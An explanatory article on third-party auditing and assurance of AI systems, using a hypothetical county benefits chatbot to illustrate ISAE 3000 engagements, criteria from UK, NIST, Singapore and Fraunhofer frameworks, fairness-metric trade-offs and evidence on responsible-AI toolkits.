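# Third-party auditing and assurance tools for responsible AI

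## What an audit of an AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, an ethical principle or a claim the organisation has made about itself. Governments, companies and research bodies have published many principles for responsible AI, such as fairness, safety and transparency, and an audit is one way for outsiders to check whether a particular system or developer meets them. AI auditing is new and its vocabulary comes from several older trades, so the same word can mean different things in different papers.

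### The vocabulary

Evaluation is the broadest of the common terms. It covers any measuring or judging of what a system does or how an organisation works, with or without a pass mark. A team that asks a chatbot 500 questions and counts the right answers has evaluated it. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses both words this way and treats an audit as a kind of assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims so that others can rely on the result.

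Auditing is part of assurance, which means gathering and communicating evidence about a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and places several activities under it. A bias audit looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, and a compliance audit reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies and outside rules. Conformity assessment shows that a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. Formal verification establishes that a system satisfies a specification, often by mathematical proof. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, and an audit can supply the evidence for it. Accreditation is recognition that the certifier is competent.

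Authors disagree most sharply over the terms "audit" and "assurance". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as punitive, focused on outcomes and done mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines the process behind the outcomes, runs through the system's whole life and aims to improve it. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. Accountants treat a financial audit as one kind of assurance, and their general standard, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information. They class helping a client improve as consulting, although an assurance report may carry recommendations if the auditor keeps them separate from the conclusion. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance"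 may be a more apt name than "audit" when a product team checks its own work.

A separate tradition of auditing comes from social science. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who co-wrote the open-access book *Auditing AI* (2026), explained it in a Penn Engineering interview, *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). From the 1960s, researchers ran audit studies to see whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. An AI auditor in this tradition tests a system from outside, typically without the company's consent, and infers how it behaves from its outputs. Financial auditors have more access, because their clients must hand over the books.

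*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 papers on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. It compared them with audits in aerospace, which require independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests at the level of the system where the fault occurs. The papers fell well short of these requirements, and 65.5% of them proposed an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one.

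### Who checks whom

Suppose a county benefits office is buying a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about housing support in English and Spanish. The vendor's own tests are a first-party check, because the vendor made the product. If the office tries the chatbot out before signing the contract, that is a second-party check, because the office is the customer. A third-party check is done by an assessor who neither built nor bought the system.

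Papers also define "third-party" differently. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), reserve the term for auditors whom the organisation did not hire, and call a hired independent firm an "external" auditor. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, includes a colleague from another department. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), warn that an audit labelled third-party may work no differently from a first-party check if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

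ISAE 3000 divides the work more finely, into five roles. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets rules for accountants, wrote it for subjects such as sustainability reports and compliance with the law, but its terms are general enough to apply to a chatbot.

| Role | What the role involves | In the benefits-office example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The benefits office, which runs the service |
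| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces a result | The office's digital team, which tested the chatbot and wrote up its accuracy |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the auditor | The county's audit committee |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion | An outside audit firm |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the strength of the result | County councillors and claimants' advisers |

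One organisation can fill several of these roles. The benefits office, for example, could have hired the auditor itself. But the practitioner can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only user. ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, a guide from a British accountancy body, reduces the scheme to the three roles every engagement must have: responsible party, users and practitioner. Accountants call the work an attestation engagement if the practitioner checks somebody else's measurement, as here, and a direct engagement if the practitioner also does the measuring.

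The table has no row for the vendor, although the vendor probably holds much of the evidence. This problem is common with AI. Davis and colleagues point out that organisations building services on another company's model may be responsible for failures while having little control over the underlying technology.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the office has published a statement that the chatbot answers at least 95% of eligibility questions correctly in each language and passes a claimant to a caseworker on request. The audit committee wants to know whether the statement is true.

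The auditor and the committee first agree on the scope of the audit, including which version of the chatbot, which months and which of its tasks it will cover. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may accept the job only if suitable criteria exist and are available to the users, the auditor expects to be able to get the necessary evidence, and the engagement has a rational purpose. If the committee narrows the scope so much that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the auditor must normally decline. The agreed terms go into an engagement letter. For an AI system, the scope must also specify whether the auditor examines the model alone or the whole service. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. In the benefits office, the language model might be sound while the search tool attached to it fetches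 last year's payment rates, and a test of the model alone would miss the error.

The IAASB asks that an audit's criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and warns that different criteria give different measurements of the same thing. In the example, "correct" could mean that the answer matches the benefit rules in force that day, or that the claimant pressed a thumbs-up button. The auditor insists on using the rules and having two benefits specialists mark each answer.

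The auditor then collects evidence and must judge its quantity and quality. The firm draws 200 real conversations in each language, repeats part of the digital team's original test, asks staff how they update the chatbot when the rules change, and watches what happens when a claimant asks to speak to a person. The office signs a written representation that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of. If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict.

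The specialists mark 194 of the 200 English answers correct (97%), but only 166 of the 200 Spanish answers (83%). The hand-over to caseworkers works. The Spanish result shows what accountants call a misstatement, a gap between the office's report and a proper measurement. The auditor has to decide whether it is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to the people who will use the report.

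The office can reply before the conclusion is final. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without giving them undue influence over the verdict. The office shows that six of the Spanish answers marked wrong were right under a rule that had changed mid-month. The auditor checks, agrees, and raises the score to 172 out of 200, or 86%. The office also asks the firm to leave Spanish out because few claimants use it, but the firm refuses.

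Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can reach four kinds of conclusion. The auditor can accept the statement (an unmodified conclusion), accept it "except for" a particular matter (a qualified conclusion), reject it because the problem is both material and pervasive (an adverse conclusion), or decline to conclude for lack of evidence (a disclaimer). Here the problem affects only one language and a small share of the conversations, so the firm qualifies its conclusion. If the vendor had refused to release the conversation logs, the firm would probably have issued a disclaimer instead.

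The written report names the criteria, sets out who was responsible for what, summarises the work and gives the conclusion, with any recommendations kept visibly separate. It is dated, and the date matters more for AI than for most subjects because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. After that date, the auditor has no duty to run further tests but must respond appropriately on learning of facts that might have changed the report. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. In the example, there would be no follow-up unless the committee arranged it, so it books a second check for six months later and asks the office to report any change of model before then.

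### Limited and reasonable assurance

How thoroughly the auditor checks depends on the grade of assurance the parties agreed on at the start. Suppose the office repairs the Spanish service and a new audit finds nothing wrong. After a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor could give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion the office's statement about its chatbot is fairly stated in all material respects." After a limited assurance engagement, the wording would be negative, such as "Nothing in the work we did has led us to believe that the statement is materially wrong." A councillor reading quickly could mistake one for the other.

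Reasonable assurance takes more work than limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. That includes examining the office's internal controls, such as its procedure for updating answers when the law changes, and testing whether they work in practice if the conclusion relies on them. For limited assurance, the auditor may rely more on interviews and broad patterns in the data, and may look at fewer items. A small sample can miss frequent errors. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, a random sample of 20 conversations has about a 12% chance of containing no errors (0.9 to the power of 20). With 200 conversations, the chance is below one in a billion. Sampling is only one part of an audit, though, and the IAASB says that the overall level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified.

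In a limited assurance engagement, an auditor who finds signs of a material error must pursue them until the question is settled, and the report must say that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because auditors test selectively, use judgement, and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for frontier AI companies.

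The public may well expect more than either grade can offer. Accountants call this the expectations gap. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes an AI version in which people may want a promise that a service is safe and always right, but the auditor can vouch only for the provider's internal controls because they cannot examine the system itself.

### Why accounting and product safety

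According to Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2024), financial auditing arose because the shareholders of large industrial corporations needed a way to hold professional managers to account. Users and regulators are in a similar position with AI companies, which they depend on but cannot see inside. Financial auditors offered a way for an independent party to read confidential records and publish a conclusion without publishing the records. They had also already worked out how to separate error from fraud and how to check a specific claim alongside the controls that produced it. But Mökander also repeats the description of auditing as a "ritual of verification" by Michael Power, who wrote *The Audit Society*, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed that audited accounts can hide a disaster, especially where conflicts of interest weaken the auditor.

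Financial accounts only describe a business, but a chatbot acts and can hurt people directly. To address that risk, AI auditors look to product safety, where inspectors test the product itself at several stages of its life. Much of that oversight came only after deaths. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than 100 people, and they hope AI can reach similar oversight without a catastrophe first. Aviation also shows that safe parts do not guarantee a safe machine. Davis and colleagues point to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

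### What an audit leaves to others

An audit does not force anyone to change anything. It produces information, and Diakopoulos stresses that accountability follows only if someone else understands and uses it. An early case, which Metaxa recounted to Penn Engineering, shows how much can depend on who uses the information. American Airlines had built SABRE, a booking system for travel agents, and rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from the search results. They compiled data on the pattern. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, American's president replied, in effect, that of course the system favoured American, since that was why the company had built it. The company had not been embarrassed into changing course by the evidence, but the Board made the practice illegal by banning what it called "display bias".

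The benefits office's audit committee is in the same position as the Board. It can switch off the Spanish service until the vendor repairs it, or file the report and take no further action. The auditor cannot force it to choose either option.

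## From principles to criteria that can be checked

The benefits office made its auditor's job easier by publishing a numerical claim. Two careful auditors could apply a principle such as transparency to the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions, because the principle gives them no number to check. Someone first has to turn the principle into criteria, and their choices can decide whether the system passes.

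### Transparency in a customer-service chatbot

The UK government's transparency principle is that AI systems "should be appropriately transparent and explainable". *Ethics in Action* (2024), a guide from the British technology trade body techUK, ties what is appropriate to risk. For a low-risk system, it may be enough for people to have a basic understanding of the AI's role. In healthcare or criminal justice, regulators may call for a more detailed explanation of how the system reaches its decisions.

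That still leaves at least four things to check in the county's chatbot. Do claimants know they are talking to a machine? Can they find out why it gave a particular answer? Do they know what happens to their data? Could an expert trace an answer back to the model version and documents used to produce it? A chatbot could do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own claim. The table works through the first claim, with invented figures.

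| Step | What it is | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A value in general terms | Transparency |
| Specific claim | A statement about this system that could be false | Claimants know that a machine is answering them |
| Indicator | Something observable that bears on the claim | The share of people who, after using the chatbot, can correctly say what answered them |
| Measure | A procedure that produces a result | In each language, 200 claimants try the chatbot and then fill in a short questionnaire |
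| Threshold | The result needed to pass | At least 90% correct in each language |
| Required evidence | Records that let someone else check the result | The questionnaire, recruitment records, raw answers, the chatbot's version number and dated screenshots of its opening notice |

It would be easier to check whether the opening screen carries a notice about AI. Suppose the notice appears in every logged conversation, but only 150 of the 200 English-speaking testers (75%) realise they were talking to a machine, because the chatbot has a human name and the notice is in small grey type. The chatbot would pass on this easier indicator but fail on the one in the table.

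The criterion should also specify whether the sample has to reach 90% or whether the auditor must be confident that the true share among all claimants does. If 184 of 200 testers answer correctly, the sample score is 92%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 95%. That result would meet the first version but not the second, which would take about 189 correct answers. The right threshold may also depend on what claimants are discussing. The county might accept that one claimant in ten is mistaken when the questions are about opening hours, but not when people are describing violence at home.

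### How four frameworks make the translation

The UK's framework stays near the top of this chain. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles: AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; their workings should be as open and explainable as the situation requires; they should treat people fairly; organisations should oversee them and be accountable for them; and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions and seek a remedy. Existing regulators interpret the principles for their own sectors, and technical standards are meant to supply the methods. In the words of the government's guide, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For a bias audit, the guide lists questions that standards can help with, including what "bias" means in the context, which metrics to use and what result is acceptable. The last of these includes the question "Is some bias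 acceptable?", for which the guide refers readers to two international standards without giving its own answer.

Organisations then have to work out what the principles mean for a particular system. techUK describes how Kainos, a technology company, did this for the UK's Defence AI Centre. A data ethicist guided project teams through the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles, and the teams listed possible benefits, harms and remedies for each system. They considered, for example, what would happen if someone used the system in a setting it was not designed for. Their answers typically informed the test plans.

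The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and the risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (act on them). NIST wrote the framework for any organisation and any use, so the county would still have to choose its own indicators and thresholds.

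The framework is also being revised. In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The accompanying diagram shows the same four functions. An auditor who uses the NIST framework needs to state which version, because a later one may have different criteria.

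Singapore designed its AI governance framework to be testable from the start. In *Developing MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework 1.0* (2021), the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) set out a structure consisting of a definition of each principle, testable criteria for it, steps for checking each criterion, and metrics. The resulting framework, AI Verify, has been available for traditional AI since 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation has announced an extension to generative AI in its *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

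The checklist, *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. Under each principle it lists desired outcomes, the processes that should lead to them and the evidence for each process. The user ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add details. One item that closely fits the county's chatbot calls for labels or disclaimers so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and suggests questionnaires, interviews or recorded test sessions to check whether they have understood.

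AI Verify leaves much of the judgement to the company being assessed. The system's owner chooses the fairness metric and sets how much repeated answers may vary. For generative AI, people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the test scores are acceptable. Many items also concern whether a process took place, so a company could record a poor fairness score and still truthfully tick "yes" for those items.

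*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is the most detailed of the four translations of principles into criteria. In more than 160 pages, it covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessor first rates the damage a failure could do as low, medium or high. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, but reliability can never be rated low. In one example, a company's system for customer queries gets a medium rating for transparency because staff would struggle to explain an output to customers who asked. The rating would be high if the lack of transparency could break a law.

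The assessor then identifies the specific risks, sets an objective for each and chooses criteria, with a target range for every metric and a written justification. Next, the developer documents what it has done to reduce or test for each risk in the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation. An assessor can rely on the developer's test results or, for a higher level of assurance, run new tests. The assessor judges whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, so a system does not automatically fail if it misses a criterion. The assessor then looks for trade-offs between the dimensions.

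Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal thresholds, because a number that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. They illustrate this with the BLEU score, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Other criteria in the catalogue remain vague. One suggested test of an explanation is whether "a significant proportion" of test users find it clear, which leaves the assessor to decide what counts as significant. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but cumbersome to use, since a developer who wants to check everything about the data has to consult all six dimensions.

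The frameworks also place the same facts under different principles. AI Verify includes telling people they are dealing with AI under transparency. Fraunhofer's catalogue puts it under autonomy and control, and limits transparency to how the model works and reaches its outputs. Two auditors could therefore both pass the county's chatbot on transparency after testing different things.

### When criteria conflict

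Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that revealing a model's settings makes it more transparent but can also open new routes for attackers. Some definitions of fairness are mathematically impossible for a system to meet all at once.

Suppose the county also uses a model that flags benefit claims likely to contain errors, so that a caseworker can check them before payment. Four quantities describe how the model performs for one group of claimants:

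- **p**, the base rate, is the share of claims that really contain an error.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of claims with errors that the model flags.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged claims that really contain an error.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that the model flags anyway.

Out of N claims, N × p contain errors, and the model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. A share PPV of all flags is right and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. The number of wrong flags is therefore N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of correct claims, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

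FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two terms are the same for both, so any difference in their base rates produces a difference in their false positive rates. The table shows 1,000 claims from each of two groups, with PPV and TPR both at 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Claims with errors | 500 | 200 |
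| Claims rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 300/500 = 0.6 | 120/200 = 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 80/800 = 0.10 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model catches the same share of errors in each. Yet people with correct claims are four times as likely to face a check in group A as in group B.

Adjusting the model would only shift the inequality to another measure. If the county kept precision at 0.6 and cut group A's false positive rate to 0.10, the model would catch only 15% of the errors in group A, against 60% in group B. To keep catching 60% in group A at that false positive rate, the model's precision there would have to rise to about 0.86, and a flagged claim would then be more likely to contain an error in group A than in group B. The conflict goes away only in special cases, such as equal base rates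 or a model that never flags a correct claim.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The tool's maker replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, both statements could be true.

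An auditor can test for fairness only against a specific definition. AI Verify offers several metrics, including equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates and equal precision, and a decision tree to help the company choose among them. Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 definitions of fairness and require the developer to document how it handles any that conflict.

### The value choices behind a threshold

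One objection to auditing against fixed criteria is that a threshold can make a moral or political decision look technical. If the county's model passes because its precision is the same in both groups, that result depends on somebody's decision that equal precision matters more than protecting people in group A from needless checks. It also depends on which groups somebody chose to compare. If the county compares only men and women, the audit will not reveal a gap between English and Spanish speakers.

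However, without a threshold, an auditor who judged fairness case by case would still have to decide how many needless checks were too many, and nobody else could see what limit the auditor had used. A written criterion gives people something to challenge. An adviser working with group A could take the false positive rate of 0.40 to the councillors and ask why the county put precision first. Similarly, the BLEU thresholds show that the roadmap treats mistakes in medical letters as more serious than mistakes in social media posts, and a doctor could argue that 45 is still too low.

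This reply works only if the people affected can see the criteria and have some way to get them changed. Fraunhofer's catalogue requires a detailed justification for the chosen definition of fairness and its target range, but this goes into technical documentation that claimants may never see. AI Verify includes consulting affected communities, such as representatives of elderly or disabled people, on the right definition of fairness, though only "where feasible". Timing matters too, because a company that chooses its metric after seeing the results can pick one it passes. The county could avoid this by publishing its criteria and its reasons for them before the auditor runs the first test.

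## Practice guides, checklists and toolkits

Most practice guides, checklists and toolkits are for developers, buyers and managers who want to act on a principle before anyone audits them. These people have usually made most of the important choices about a system by the time an auditor arrives, and the auditor depends on them to have kept records. The word "toolkit" has a broad meaning in this field. The UK government's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is a web page that links to four sets of resources, one of which is another toolkit. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI UK, uses the word for almost any collection of software, resources and guidance that helps people develop and manage AI responsibly.

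### From prompt cards to control catalogues

The least structured of these documents are decks of cards. Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues introduced one such deck in *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* because researchers often find it hard to know where, when and how to start with responsible innovation, which means considering the wider effects of a technology while developing it. The deck has 34 cards on 16 aspects of the subject, with questions to discuss and actions to consider. The county benefits office could use them to discuss whether people in a housing crisis should be talking to a chatbot. An auditor would learn very little from that discussion unless somebody wrote down what the team decided. If the team drew up an action plan, the auditor could compare it with what the team later did.

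Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu (2023), of the Australian research body Gradient Institute, wrote the practice guide *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* for the country's National AI Centre. They set out 26 practices under Australia's eight voluntary principles. For each practice, they explain who should carry it out and when, point to existing tools, and note where no good tool exists. They also warn that companies buying AI from a vendor remain responsible for how it operates.

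One of the 26 practices, "enable external scrutiny", involves three kinds of record. A system fact sheet gives the system's purpose, intended uses and limitations. A data fact sheet describes the quality of the data, how well it represents the people concerned, and the assumptions made in preparing it. A decision registry records each important choice, who made it and why. The registry is probably the most useful to an auditor. If the county's registry shows that a manager accepted weaker Spanish answers in March to meet a launch date, the auditor knows whom to interview. The auditor also has reason to doubt that the office's later claim of 95% accuracy in both languages was an honest mistake.

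The National AI Centre has since moved to shorter advice. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, from October 2025, has six essential practices, including deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring, and keeping human control.

A questionnaire takes less effort to work through than a guide. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted one, *AI Management Essentials* (2024), particularly for small firms and start-ups. Its ten sections were based on the NIST framework, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The questions covered how an organisation manages AI, not whether any particular product worked. The first question was whether the organisation keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses. Organisations that answered "yes" then said what proportion of their systems were in the record, how often they updated it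 and whether they asked suppliers for documentation. Those that answered "no" skipped to the next section. In the questions on fairness, organisations had to say whether they had clear definitions of fairness for all, some or none of their systems that directly affect people, and whether they had ways to detect unfair outcomes.

A completed form of this kind records an organisation's claims about itself. An auditor can use it as a list of things to ask for. For example, if the benefits office ticks "all" for the systems in its record, the record should include the chatbot and its documents. But the respondent only ticks boxes and attaches nothing, whereas Singapore's AI Verify checklist at least specifies the evidence that should exist for each process.

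DSIT received 65 responses to its consultation. Most respondents liked the questionnaire, but some found the language too technical, and firms that used another company's model often could not see how the vendor had trained it. An overwhelming majority agreed that requiring government suppliers to complete the questionnaire would encourage good practice. Respondents also pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers. The government announced on 6 February, in DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), that it would not publish the tool or require suppliers to use it. The government plans narrower guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI.

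Auditors have written some of the checklists. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, produced a catalogue and a "helper tool" with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. According to the NAO, the catalogue lists the risks specific to AI and turns them into expectations that an auditor can check at each stage of a system's life. It covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, change control and live operation. The helper tool sets out the controls, or routine safeguards, that an auditor should expect to find, such as a rule that a second person must approve any change. In the benefits office, an auditor looking at change control might ask who approved the vendor's last model update and which test results that person had seen beforehand. Public bodies can also read the catalogue and prepare the evidence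 while they build the system.

The same offices, without Brazil, had published an earlier version in November 2020. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* gave public auditors guidance on a subject where they had little. One risk described in the NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* is that developers pursue a performance metric and neglect compliance and fairness. At the time, the NAO was finding few examples of machine learning in public decisions. It has since published questions for audit committees. One of them, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, is whether the organisation is clear about why it is using AI. For data protection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published its *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), which is for audits of machine-learning systems.

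### A prototype for third-party assurance

Outside assessors have to turn interviews and documents into a conclusion. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues released a four-part prototype for the whole process.

The first component is a responsibility matrix, with a row for each group of people and a column for each stage of the system's life. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The stages run from deciding whether AI is worth using, through data, modelling and testing, to monitoring the live system. Each cell shows how much responsibility a group had at that stage, and so where the assessor should question more closely. The second component is an interview protocol with questions for each group. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documentation.

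The assessor uses this material to fill in the third component, a maturity matrix that describes four levels of practice for each topic: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. The assessor rates the process and the outcome separately. For monitoring, for example, a team is Lagging on process if it has not thought about how to monitor the system. To be Industry-Leading, its monitoring must cover data, outputs and wider effects, and the team must plan regular interviews with users and the people affected.

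The fourth component is a report template that borrows from financial auditing. It covers the scope, the people interviewed, the records reviewed, the opinion, the basis for it and the recommendations. The recommendations use the wording of the next level up in the maturity matrix. The assessor grades each stage.

| What the assessor finds in a stage | Grade for that stage |
|---|---|
| Too little access to rate at least one topic | 1: inadequate access |
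| At least one topic is Lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| At least one topic is Basic and none is Lagging | 3: meets the baseline, but not shown to meet best practice |
| Every topic is Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4: meets best practice |

A system's overall grade is the grade of its worst stage. The template lists 41 topics, each with a process rating and an outcome rating, and a single Lagging among these 82 ratings limits an otherwise excellent system to grade 2. This stops a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average, but readers learn little from the overall grade, since a system with one weakness and a system with 40 can both get a 2. They need the full grid of ratings, which the template includes. Grade 1, like an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, means the auditor lacked the evidence to judge. If the chatbot's vendor withheld its data records,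 the benefits office would get a 1 however well it had done everything else.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut the project down. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked what they thought. Three of the experts came from financial services, two from a car company and one from a non-profit.

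The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool came about because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use the tool, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what both teams could remember, which is one reason Kim and colleagues recommend bringing in an assessor early.

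The experts found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn, but some expected different assessors to reach different judgements. One thought it was too high-level, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at the car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Some non-technical interviewees struggled with the questions, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

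Kim and colleagues tested only half of the prototype. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they could not check outcomes. By the prototype's own rules, both systems would presumably have received grade 1. The researchers also applied the framework themselves, revised it after the first case, and interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They had no comparison group, so a competent consultant might have heard the same complaints about the tagging tool without using the framework. PwC, which sells assurance, is one of the sponsors of the research centre that funded the work. Kim and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and say that researchers would need a randomised study that follows organisations over time to establish that the framework improves AI systems.

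### Do organisations use them?

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It held 939 entries on 31 July 2025, down from more than 1,000 before a review removed some. According to RAi UK, the catalogue does not assess whether the tools are relevant or effective, and there is little evidence that organisations use any of them widely. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

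In December 2023, the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, reviewed 18 AI governance tools in *Risky Analysis* and found that more than a third mentioned or recommended methods it considered faulty. These included some uses of SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques for explaining a model's output. The Australian guide of the same year lists both, although Reid and colleagues caution that explanations based on the importance of particular inputs are often misleading. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and surveyed several hundred audit tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but much less help with discovering harms or holding anyone to account for them.

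Since then, the OECD has removed entries from its catalogue, the NAO has written guidance for outside auditors as well as for the bodies they audit, and Kim and colleagues have drawn on the tools in Ojewale's survey to build their maturity matrix. Evidence on whether the tools work has grown much more slowly.

The most closely observed trial of a toolkit in a business is RAKE (Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange). Researchers from Nottingham, Oxford and Warwick worked with Kainos, the technology company that helped the UK's Defence AI Centre apply its ethical principles. They first asked Kainos's delivery managers, who run software projects for clients, what they already knew about responsible innovation. According to a presentation by RAi UK (2025), eight managers then used the 34 cards in their ordinary work with teams and clients and filled in an anonymous weekly survey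 for eight weeks. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked the managers how the process had gone and whether their views had changed.

The managers were mostly positive. The cards led teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for a job, and people engaged more when they handled physical cards than when they looked at points on a board. The cards also structured discussions and helped teams draw up action plans. But they took extra time, managers were unsure how some clients would react, and teams found it hard to identify everyone with a stake in a project. Kainos concluded that the approach might not speed up work but could lead to better results overall. The project then began turning the cards into a free toolkit for the whole delivery process.

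The trial involved eight people at one company, a partner in the research, which is a small base for any conclusion. Two of the cards' creators also worked on RAKE. The managers reported their own impressions, and nobody compared their finished systems with those of teams that had no cards. The same limits apply to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice cards TAS final report* (2024), in which the group behind the cards reported positive feedback from 61 people. The trial does show that busy commercial teams can fit the cards into client work for two months, and it gives a believable account of the obstacles.

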